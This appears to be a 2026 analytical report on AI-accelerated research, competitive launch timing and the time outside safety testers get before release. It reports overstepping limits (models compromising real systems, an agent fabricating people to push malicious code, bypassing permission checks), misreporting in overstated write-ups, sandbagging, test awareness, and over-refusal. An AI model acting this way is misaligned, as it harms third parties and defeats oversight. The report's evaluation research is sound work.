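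The share of research that Claude could lead comes closest to what Mollick had in mind. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by the middle of 2027. But a model probably masters the easier projects first, so the remaining three quarters of the research may take longer than the first quarter. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes letting the public track AI's share of research, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute.

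OpenAI's comparable measure is the ratio of agent working days to human working days. It tracks how heavily the company uses agents, but ten agents that each spend a day failing at the same problem still add ten days to the agent total. A day of agent work can also be worth much more or much less than a day of a researcher's work.

Employees' estimates of their own speed are even weaker evidence. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) also found that in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a later round, developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both results were also consistent with no effect. The true benefit could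 be much larger, because some of the developers and tasks that stood to gain most were missing from the experiment.

It is also unclear what "12 times faster" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strictly defines an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. AI would have to be as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff do four hours' work in every hour, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The article considers a gain that large very unlikely for Mythos. An employee who clicks on an emoji may be thinking only of the tasks that AI does well.

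Cotra is less dismissive of the October polls because she reached a similar number by a different method. Better algorithms are one source of progress, alongside larger training runs. If they supply half of it, they have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments is fixed, labour has to rise by the square of the desired gain, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

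That agrees well with the employees' answer of 12, but it depends on compute for experiments staying fixed. If compute rises in step with labour, as Tadepalli expects, the four- to ninefold increase falls to two- or threefold. Anthropic could then have doubled its rate of progress even if the employees were overestimating their own speed several times over.

### Why faster coding shortens the cycle less

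Suppose coding takes 40% of the time needed to develop a model, and AI makes it five times as fast. The other 60% takes as long as before, and the coding shrinks from 40% to 8%. The whole job now takes 68% of its former time, so it is only about 1.5 times as fast. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times as fast:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If coding takes 24 days of a 60-day development cycle, making it five times as fast would shorten the cycle to about 41 days. Even if coding took no time, the cycle would last 36 days. For a fivefold speedup in coding to halve the cycle, coding would have to make up 62.5% of the original time.

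The remaining time includes training runs, experiments that wait for available chips, safety tests, and decisions about what to try next. AI may help with some of these, but an experiment that a researcher can now set up in an afternoon may still need a week to run. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, made a similar point about Anthropic's claims in June, citing bottlenecks in data and compute.

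The formula assumes that people keep doing the same work, so it may underestimate how much AI speeds up development. One researcher told METR that before AI assistance, people skipped some experiments because an idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. This may not shorten any particular project, but it gives the lab more chances to find an improvement, so the next model may be better even if it takes just as long to develop.

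Faster progress doesn't necessarily lead to more frequent releases. A lab that improves its models twice as fast can release the same improvement in half the time, or keep its schedule and release twice the improvement. OpenAI's flagship releases have not become more frequent since GPT-5, although its researchers, like Anthropic's, use AI heavily. Anthropic's releases have become more frequent, but only because it now has two top model lines at once. Even if AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's research, releases within each line have not visibly doubled in frequency.

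### Google's account and Epoch AI's experiment

Unlike Anthropic, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not yet sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI was writing most of its production code, but its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment, two of the rival explanations for Mollick's pattern.

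AI writes most of the new code at both Google and Anthropic, so that share is evidently a poor guide to how fast a lab is progressing. Google's result is also evidence against the idea that heavy use of AI automatically speeds up research, but it does not refute METR's estimate for Anthropic, because the two companies may use AI differently and their progress was measured on different indexes.

A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave AI much more credit. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His view may reflect newer models than the October figures did. Both statements could also be true of the same period, because if improvements are becoming harder to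 find, a lab may need more and more help from AI to keep progressing at its old rate.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could do part of this research by themselves. It asked them to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence that they can invent one.

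This was one problem, and the labs have stronger models that they haven't released. Still, the result agrees with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Anthropic's researchers had seen only "signs of life". Even if a model can't invent a good method, it can save researchers time by coding and running experiments to test theirs. But the models' write-ups in Epoch AI's test overstated their results, so a lab that delegates whole projects would have to spend some of the time it saves checking the write-ups.

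## Competition between labs and the timing of launches

Research determines when a lab has a better model to offer, but the lab chooses the launch date. Rivalry probably affects some of these dates. Labs often launch within days of each other, which many observers see as a race, but launches this close together would also happen fairly often by chance. The speed at which models replace each other at the top of the rankings and in customers' software is better evidence of competition.

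### Launches close together

In late 2025, four labs released leading models within 25 days. xAI's Grok 4.1 came out on November 17, Google's Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on November 24 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on December 11. Epoch AI dates DeepSeek-V3.2 to the same period. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, reportedly within minutes of each other. Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI then released models in the first week of September.

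Companies rarely say that they launched a model because a rival did. OpenAI came closest to saying so in early December 2025, two weeks after Gemini 3 Pro appeared. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within days. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, told reporters that the extra resources had helped with the model but were not the reason it was coming out that week.

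Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Opus 5.5 was Anthropic's first release since the company called for "pacing the frontier". The launch page promoted its performance, cost and safety, and Anthropic stressed that outside evaluators had tested the model before release.

Labs may launch some models to fix problems with the previous one. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) notes that users of Claude Code filed 35 reports of unwarranted refusals in April 2026, the month Opus 4.7 came out, more than in any earlier month. Opus 4.8 followed after 42 days. Users then complained that Opus 5 buried its answers in explanation and rewrote large sections of code to fix small bugs, and Opus 5.5 followed after 60 days. But the gaps between Opus releases were about as long when they didn't follow such complaints, so only the 42-day gap hints at a hurried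 fix.

Two labs are also more likely to launch on the same day by chance than it seems, because labs favour certain days of the week. Eight of OpenAI's nine flagships from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra came out on a Thursday, as did three of the six Opus models Anthropic released in that period. If Anthropic had picked its three Thursdays at random from the 67 available, the chance that at least one would match an OpenAI launch would have been about 32%. If both companies also prefer to launch in the morning, two launches minutes apart are not much more surprising than two on the same day.

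A week with four launches would not be very rare even if labs chose their dates independently. A lab that launches every 44 days, Nikkei's average, has about a 16% chance of launching in any given week. With nine such labs, four or more would launch in the same week about twice a year.

If OpenAI were timing its flagships to answer Anthropic's, the wait for an OpenAI flagship should be shorter after an Opus launch than after a random date. Between August 2025 and November 2026, the average wait was 27 days after an Opus launch and 34 days after a random date. There were only six Opus launches in that period, too few for this difference to be strong evidence. Only the first three waits, of 17, 0 and 7 days, were shorter than the 34-day average, and the last three were 42, 41 and 56 days.

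These tests can't rule out racing. After a rival's launch, a lab can bring forward a model that is almost ready or cut short the final round of improvements, even though it can't develop a new model in two weeks. Either change would move the launch date by days or weeks, which is hard to detect in such short lists. Proof would have to come from inside a lab, such as a launch plan that changed after a rival's announcement.

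### How long a model stays in first place

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it on February 29, 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models from then through June 2026, and their median time in first place was about seven weeks. The longest of these leads were 98 days for o1, 96 for o1-mini and 84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the figures show how long rivals needed to match GPT-4 and that competition has become much fiercer since then. They may overstate competition between labs, however, because a lab can replace its own leading model. OpenAI ended the leads of o1-mini, o3-pro and GPT-5 by releasing better models.

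The leading lab changes less often than the leading model. OpenAI held first place from June 10 to November 18, 2025, with three successive models. On the scores Epoch AI published in mid-2026, OpenAI regained first place from Google 23 days later, on December 11, and still held it in June 2026, though the leading model changed every few weeks during that half-year.

Some of these leads were tiny, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error. On February 5, 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex beat Opus 4.6 by 0.3 points. In the mid-2026 scores, Claude Fable 5 never took the lead because GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead. In the September edition, that order was reversed and Fable 5 held first place for at least nine weeks, so leads were not obviously getting shorter.

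Direct comparisons by users also put the top labs close together. On the Arena leaderboard, users vote for the better of two models' answers, and the site converts the votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the labs' best ratings in March 2026 as 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that voters should prefer its model about 53% of the time. DeepSeek, at 1,424, should still win 39% of its comparisons with Anthropic's model. According to the report, competition will probably shift towards cost, reliability and performance in particular fields.

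### The open-weight lag

A lab that sells access to its model also has to compete with free open-weight models. Epoch AI found that between January 1 and May 28, 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. It calculated the lag for each day by taking the best open-weight model available and counting back to the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

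The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI used a lenient test, counting an open-weight model as caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the resampled versions of the index. If the open-weight model's actual score had to be higher than the leader's, the average lag would be six months. The average gap was 8 points on the index, or almost seven months at the recent trend of 14 points a year, so six months seems closer to what most people would mean by a lag.

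Both figures may also be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Closed labs also sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and the index can't include a model that nobody outside the lab has tested.

The lag between closed and open-weight models has not shrunk as releases have become more frequent. An earlier Epoch AI study found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Stanford HAI also found that the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026.

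A lag of four to six months is two or three times as long as the usual gap between one lab's flagships. By the time anyone can download a model as good as a closed lab's flagship, the lab has probably replaced that flagship at least once. This gives the lab a reason to keep launching even if no other closed lab is close behind, because it can charge high prices only for what the free models can't yet do.

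### How quickly customers move

A lab gains more from having the leading model if customers switch to it. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, can see some of this switching because its AI Gateway service routes requests from developers' software to hundreds of models. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reported in November that a model's share of use on the service halves in six weeks. Most of the traffic went to models less than two months old.

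The two findings are consistent. If models arrived at a steady rate, and each one's share peaked at launch and then halved every six weeks, about 63% of the traffic would go to models under two months old.

A model's share of traffic can fall faster than its customers leave, because total traffic is growing. Token volume on Vercel's AI Gateway grew by 29% in June, according to the July edition of the company's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). At that rate, a model whose own traffic stayed constant would lose half its share in about 12 weeks, and a model whose share halved in six weeks would have lost only 29% of its own traffic. Growth may have been different in the autumn, but the half-life almost certainly exaggerates how fast people abandon old models.

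Vercel's customers are also unusually free to switch models. They use a gateway partly so that they can do this without signing up with another supplier. The first edition of Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* found no loyalty to specific labs among users of open models, and that high-volume workloads used more than 30 different models on average. A hospital or bank that has to approve each model separately would switch less freely.

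Tunguz (2026), in *The AI Colander*, looks at customers rather than traffic and estimates that AI models keep between high single digits and about 40% of their customers after five months, whereas ordinary software companies keep roughly 90%. A six-week half-life would leave 8% after five months, at the low end of the range for AI models. The most loyal groups, at 40%, would have a half-life of almost four months.

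Some old models remain popular even on Vercel. In Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* for the three months to mid-November 2026, 10.2% of teams used Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had released thirteen months earlier. A slightly smaller share, 9.6%, used Opus 5.5, which was available for less than eight weeks of that period. Haiku 4.5 is a small model for simple, frequent jobs, and teams whose jobs already work with it may have little reason to switch.

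A low price can attract customers as quickly as a new flagship model does. The June edition of Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's share of Vercel's tokens rose from under 1% to 17% in one month, while its share of spending stayed near 1%. GLM-5.2, another open-weight model from China, was among the most used models within two weeks of its release, though neither it nor DeepSeek's models led the capability rankings. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* reports that most of the token share Google lost in July went to DeepSeek.

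| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of Vercel tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | Almost 9% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

The August figures, from *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), imply that customers paid almost eight times as much per token for closed models as for open-weight ones. Because of this price difference, the closed labs had lost their lead in tokens by August but still received 86% of the money spent on this one service.

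### Model fatigue

Frequent releases also tire customers, who have to decide whether each new model is worth the trouble. The clearest account of this is *Model Release Exhaustion*, by the investor Tunguz. It found that 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a gateway similar to Vercel's, went to models that were not state of the art. The six models that generated most of those tokens offered about 77% of the best models' performance at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5.

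Choosing a cheaper model is a sensible way to deal with frequent releases, but the choice may have little to do with fatigue. A team that sorts customer emails doesn't need a model that can prove theorems, and would choose the cheaper one even if releases came once a year. Still, the figures undermine the idea that everyone rushes to adopt each new flagship model.

新智元 counted 14 flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic by September 22, 2026. A company that spent three working days evaluating each one would have used 42 days, more than a fifth of one employee's working time since January, before looking at any Chinese or Google model.

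Switching models can also cause trouble that testing doesn't catch. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* warns that a change of model can alter response times, spending and failure rates without any obvious change in the code. An engineer investigating a new failure may therefore find nothing wrong in the program. Datadog sells monitoring software to address this problem, but customers who experienced the GPT-4o update of April 2025 would recognise the description.

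Many heavy users run several models at once and send each task to the one that suits it. Vercel found in May that customers were becoming more deliberate about which model they used for which work. These customers can move only their few hardest tasks to a new flagship at first and leave the rest on their existing models. This makes a new model easier to try, but it also means the lab gains less from launching it.

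### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known formal model of a race between AI labs. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

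A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team gets (1 − e)s on average by losing. To win instead, it has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its average payoff. Winning is therefore worth the risk to the second team whenever s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, or in other words when s is greater than Δ/e. The leader can't afford to be any safer than that:

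leader's safety = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the gap shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 80%. But if enmity is 0.2 or less, a gap of 0.2 is enough for the leader to take full precautions.

More competitors raise the chance of disaster mainly because the best two teams are likely to be closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is 1/(n + 1) for n teams, which is a third for two teams and a sixth for five. At maximum enmity, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. If skill matters more, so that capabilities range from 0 to 4, the figures are 23% and 45%. These percentages illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

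The paper's least intuitive result is that the danger generally rises as teams learn more about each other. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are has less reason to cut safety just enough to beat them.

The AI industry in 2026 resembles the model's conditions in several ways. There are more labs near the top than in 2023, the differences between them are small, and each lab can see from public rankings roughly where it stands. If the model is right, this should push labs to take fewer precautions. Launch dates can't show whether they have, because a lab may launch early by working faster or by testing less.

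The model's least realistic assumption is that the race ends when one team wins. In the market, a lab that loses first place can regain it within weeks, and the lab in first place doesn't necessarily attract the most spending. In May 2026, when OpenAI led the mid-2026 version of the ECI, Anthropic took 65% of the spending on Vercel's gateway and 70% to 80% of the spending on coding agents and other demanding uses. A lab that knows this has less to gain from skipping a month of tests than a team in the model does.

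A lab might still behave as if there were a finish line if it believed that AI would soon speed up AI development enough to make a small lead permanent. But such a lab would be racing to get a model to its own researchers first, and the date of the public launch would matter much less.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, want labs to track how far AI automates their research, in a form they could share if coordination became necessary. They expect labs to be reluctant to do this alone, partly because of competitive pressure. Under the race model, keeping this information secret could make rivals slightly more cautious, but it would also stop everyone else from checking how cautious they are. The model covers only what teams learn about each other's capabilities. Information that let labs verify each other's precautions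 could instead increase caution, because labs could then agree to take more of them.

### A launch as an option

*Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, sets out real-options theory, in which a firm that invests now gives up the chance to learn more first. If the investment is expensive and hard to undo, that chance may be worth more than the early profits. For AI releases, the theory suggests that a lab has less reason to delay a cheap, reversible update than a costly launch.

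Suppose that a finished model has a probability q of being sound. If it is sound, an immediate launch earns G. If it has a serious flaw, an immediate launch costs the lab L. Another month of testing would reveal the flaw, in which case the lab wouldn't launch, but the month's delay reduces the earnings from a sound model by d. The average results are:

launch now: qG − (1 − q)L

wait a month: q(G − d)

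Launching now is better when (1 − q)L is less than qd. Suppose a model is 80% likely to be sound (q), and a sound model would earn $100 million if launched now (G) and $30 million less if delayed (d). The lab should launch now if a flaw would cost it less than $120 million (L), and otherwise wait. If the flaw would cost $300 million, an immediate launch might still make money on average, but waiting would make more.

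Competition makes delay more expensive. If a lab would lose $80 million by waiting a month, instead of $30 million, because customers would sign up elsewhere, it should launch now unless a flaw would cost more than $320 million. This is the same pressure as in the race model, but it varies in degree, and a lab can reduce it by making its launches easier to reverse.

The record for software fits this account fairly well. Anthropic can quickly withdraw a bad version of Claude Code, and it updates the program far more often than it replaces its models. OpenAI could also reverse the GPT-4o update quickly, but it could not undo any impulsive acts the model had encouraged in the meantime.

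Labs also make large launches easier to reverse by giving access in stages. GPT-6 Astra went to selected customers before ordinary subscribers, much as GPT-3 had gone to selected applicants six years earlier. Staged access also limits the demand on computing capacity. A popular launch can use up chips the lab needs for its next training run, so a lab short of chips has reason to wait or to limit the number of users. A lower running cost can be enough to make a model worth launching. Customers pay 40% less to run Opus 5.5 than Opus 5 on typical workloads, so Opus 5.5 was an improvement even where it did no better than Fable 5.1.

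Open-weight models are harder for the theory to explain. A developer can't take back a model once people have downloaded it, so it should wait longer before launching to be sure the model is safe. But Moonshot AI released its open-weight models K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code at intervals of 83 and 53 days, about the pace of the closed labs. One likely reason is that L includes only the lab's own losses. If someone uses an open-weight model to harm a third party, the developer may pay little or nothing, so a launch that is risky for the public can still look safe to the company.

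OpenAI's decision to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, which Xia Qi attributes to safety and alignment problems, is the clearest recent case of a lab waiting to launch. A company that already knows its model has a flaw doesn't need a delay to discover it, and launching anyway could badly damage the company's reputation. The race model can also explain the decision, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was then first on the ECI and OpenAI had less to lose by waiting. Fable 5.2 overtook GPT-6 Astra on November 9, and OpenAI launched the reworked model eight days later. Losing first place may have led OpenAI to hurry, or the repairs may have been finished by then, since a model first planned for October was likely to be ready at about that time.

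## How long outside safety testers get before a release

If competition makes labs less careful, outside safety testers would probably get less time with each model before launch. OpenAI's outside testing shrank from months to weeks between GPT-4 in 2023 and the models of late 2024. Since then, an evaluator has typically had between three working days and four weeks. Testing times have varied without steadily declining, and for many models neither the lab nor the evaluator has published a figure.

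A few organisations do most of the outside testing. METR tests how well models work on their own, especially at AI research. SecureBio looks at biological risks and Apollo Research at deception. The UK and US governments have their own testers, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI. Outside tests add to the labs' own rather than replacing them. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of its September models itself, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

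### What an outside evaluation involves

Evaluators sign a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company also reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI then gives them access to an early checkpoint. For some tests it also provides a version with fewer safeguards, because a model that refuses to discuss a virus reveals little about what it knows. Some evaluators can also read the model's reasoning, which helps them notice when it underperforms on purpose.

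Next, the evaluators connect the model to tasks and tools, ideally on computers without internet access. Mistakes at this stage can be serious. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment online.

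Evaluators also have to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. Poor instructions or missing tools can make a dangerous model look harmless. How well they can do this depends partly on their access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the output. Grey-box access adds some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token, and lets the evaluator train it further on data of their choice. White-box access gives access to the whole model. Evaluators often get only black-box access.

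Running the tests can be quick. AISI made 122 runs with seven models on two simulated company networks between July 25 and 28, 2026, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. But the most important findings came from studying what the models had done in those runs. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI found 19 unauthorised actions across ten of the runs, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. One agent invented several people and used them to press a maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code, but a person rejected it. A count of successful attacks would not have included this episode. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and removed the safeguards, so the test doesn't show how often such actions would happen in ordinary use.

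Finally, the evaluators report to the lab, and the lab decides what to fix. It might adjust the filters that block dangerous requests, restrict who can use the model, retrain it or delay the launch. Ticong notes that Anthropic has changed its defences in response to government testers' findings. Somebody should repeat the relevant tests after a change.

### Which steps need calendar time

A lab with enough chips can run hundreds of tests at once, and software can score many of the results. Another model can do a first review of the transcripts. The slow steps mostly depend on people, such as agreeing on access, inventing a test for a new ability, finding out why a test gave a strange result, and retesting after a fix.

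Even an established test can contain errors that take a long time to find. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make a small language model train faster. By June 2026, Anthropic had been using the test for about a year, since Opus 4. It reran the test that month after discovering that all past runs had used whatever type of processor was available, which affected the measured speed. On a fixed processor, the speedup for Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 35 times to 51 times. An outside team with a week to test a model has little chance of finding a mistake like that.

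Rare behaviour is another problem. Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safeguards or switching off permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of responses. If a model does something with probability p in each response, the chance of seeing it at least once in n responses is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a behaviour appears in 0.01% of a model's responses, an evaluator who collects 2,000 responses has an 18% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 responses. A computer can produce that many quickly, but artificial tasks may never create the situations that arise in real work. Anthropic acknowledged that its evidence on alignment was somewhat weaker for Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos 5, because its staff had used the newer model less.

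Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. Evaluators can apply public benchmarks and familiar ways of provoking bad behaviour in that time, but usually can't design new methods, build software around the model or repeat failed tests. A longer period should reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. The argument is plausible, but it rests on published reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. Nobody seems to have given one team a week with a model and another team a month with it, then compared their findings.

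The number of days also doesn't show how many people did the testing. Charnock and colleagues assume that staffing stays the same, so that more days mean more hours of expert work. In practice, ten people might do more in one week than two people in three weeks. Deeper access can also save time, because an evaluator who can see the model's probabilities needs fewer repeated attempts to estimate how often it would give a dangerous answer. But using that access takes time, so a lab can't simply offer it in place of a longer testing period.

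### The record since 2024

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, has compiled the fullest list of testing times, with quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the individual entries deserve some caution. The table below uses that list for every model except Mythos 5.1, whose figure comes from Anthropic's system card. The testing window runs from the evaluator's first access to the release. A dash means that there is no published starting date.

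| Model | Release | Evaluator | Testing window | Reported time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Sep 12, 2024 | METR | 15 days | 12 days |
| o1-preview | Sep 12, 2024 | METR | 9 days | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | METR | – | 1 week for most of the work |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 27, 2025 | METR | – | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | Apr 16, 2025 | METR | – | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) |
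| GPT-5 | Aug 7, 2025 | METR | 28 days | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 29, 2025 | AISI | 7 days | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 19, 2025 | METR | 15 days | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 24, 2025 | AISI | 11 days | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 5, 2026 | AISI | – | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 23, 2026 | SecureBio | 21 days | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Sep 1, 2026 | METR | – | 10 business days |

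METR's time with a model rose from about a week in early 2025 to three weeks with GPT-5, then fell to two. Its two weeks with Mythos 5.1 were still twice what it had with GPT-4.5. Whether the trend looks like a decline or an improvement therefore depends on whether the comparison starts with GPT-5 or six months earlier.

The record of the UK institute, AISI, looks worse. It had under a week with Sonnet 4.5, eight days (six of them working days) with Opus 4.5 in November, and three working days with Opus 4.6. Its working time therefore halved from one Opus model to the next. CAISI had a one-week window for both Opus models, so the UK figures don't represent all of Anthropic's outside testing. Anthropic itself described the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

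The last two columns of the table are easy to confuse, but a long window before release can contain a short evaluation. METR first received a version of GPT-5 four weeks before the launch but reported three weeks of work, and SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 two weeks before its release. Any days left after testing may be useful because they give the lab a chance to respond. METR gave OpenAI preliminary results six days before GPT-5 came out and five days before GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did. It finished testing the o1 models three days before their launch. A lab can change a filter in three days, but retraining the model and testing it again would almost certainly delay the release.

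Two or three weeks of testing are also harder to fit into the schedule than they used to be. SecureBio began work on GPT-5.5 exactly four weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 launched three weeks later. Those three weeks were 43% of the gap between the two flagships, but would have been only 2% of the 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Pressure on testers can therefore grow even when their time with each model stays the same.

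The biggest weakness of the record is that it is incomplete. Labs often mention an outside test without saying how long it lasted. The list has only one entry for Google, whose testers had Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" in early 2024. Evaluators also don't examine every model. METR lists no evaluation in partnership with OpenAI between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, though OpenAI released four other flagships during that time. If labs are more willing to publish the length of a test when it is long enough to reflect well on them, the true average is shorter than the table suggests.

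### No access before launch

AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release on September 1, 2026. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a major model had been withheld from the institute before launch. The newspaper also said that comparable American organisations did get access, and that UK officials feared a protectionist turn among US labs.

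Anthropic hasn't given a reason, but it probably wasn't lack of time, because METR had two weeks with the same model. Anthropic had paused some outside cybersecurity tests after AISI reported Mythos 5's misconduct in August, which may have contributed. AISI had not lost access to American models in general, since it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's release the same week.

AISI could still test Mythos 5.1 later and find problems, but as Ticong points out, it missed the period when Anthropic could have changed the safeguards before anyone used the model. Mythos 5.1 went only to approved customers, which limits the harm from missing that period. Fable 5.1, which has the same weights and stronger safeguards, went to everyone on the same day.

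### The Financial Times report of 2025

The best-known claim that testing time has shrunk dates from April 2025, before most of the evidence in this report, when the Financial Times reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3. People involved in the testing described it as less thorough and short of resources, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

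According to the report, OpenAI had also promised to check whether someone could make its models more dangerous by training them further, for example on biological data, but had reported such results only for older, weaker models. These checks require specialised data and outside experts. The safety report for o3-mini, for example, gave a result for a specially trained GPT-4o but none for newer models. In the same report, a former technical employee objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints instead of the finished product.

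OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. It said no standard required the extra training, but that it followed best practice and documented what it did.

Comparing six months for GPT-4 with days for o3 mixes two different measurements. Six months is roughly how long OpenAI spent on GPT-4 after training it. Outside experts joined at various times from August 2022, and nobody has published how long each expert had the model. The o3 figure apparently describes how long individual testers had access. Some of them may well have had only days, but METR had at least 15.

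There was still a real decline in testing time. Outside testers began work on GPT-4 about seven months before its launch and on GPT-4o about two and a half months before. METR started on o1-mini 15 days before its launch. These models differed in how new they were, and METR may not have been the first outsider to see o1-mini, but differences in counting alone can't easily explain so large a decline. The decline came before the Financial Times report, and four months after the report METR got its longest testing period on the list, for GPT-5.

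### Evaluations that reached a limit

The clearest case of an outside tester having too little time is Apollo Research's work on Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received one checkpoint on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26, and the model launched on February 5. Apollo has indicated that it had fewer days to test than those dates imply. It decided that the experiments it needed would take "a significant amount of time" to develop, and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on schedule and reported Apollo's decision in the system card.

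Apollo probably needed new experiments because Opus 4.6 can often distinguish a test from real use, even when it doesn't say so, according to its system card, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*. A model that recognises a test for deception may behave well only during the test, so passing would be little evidence of how it behaves in real use. More time would have let Apollo work on this problem, but might not have been enough to solve it.

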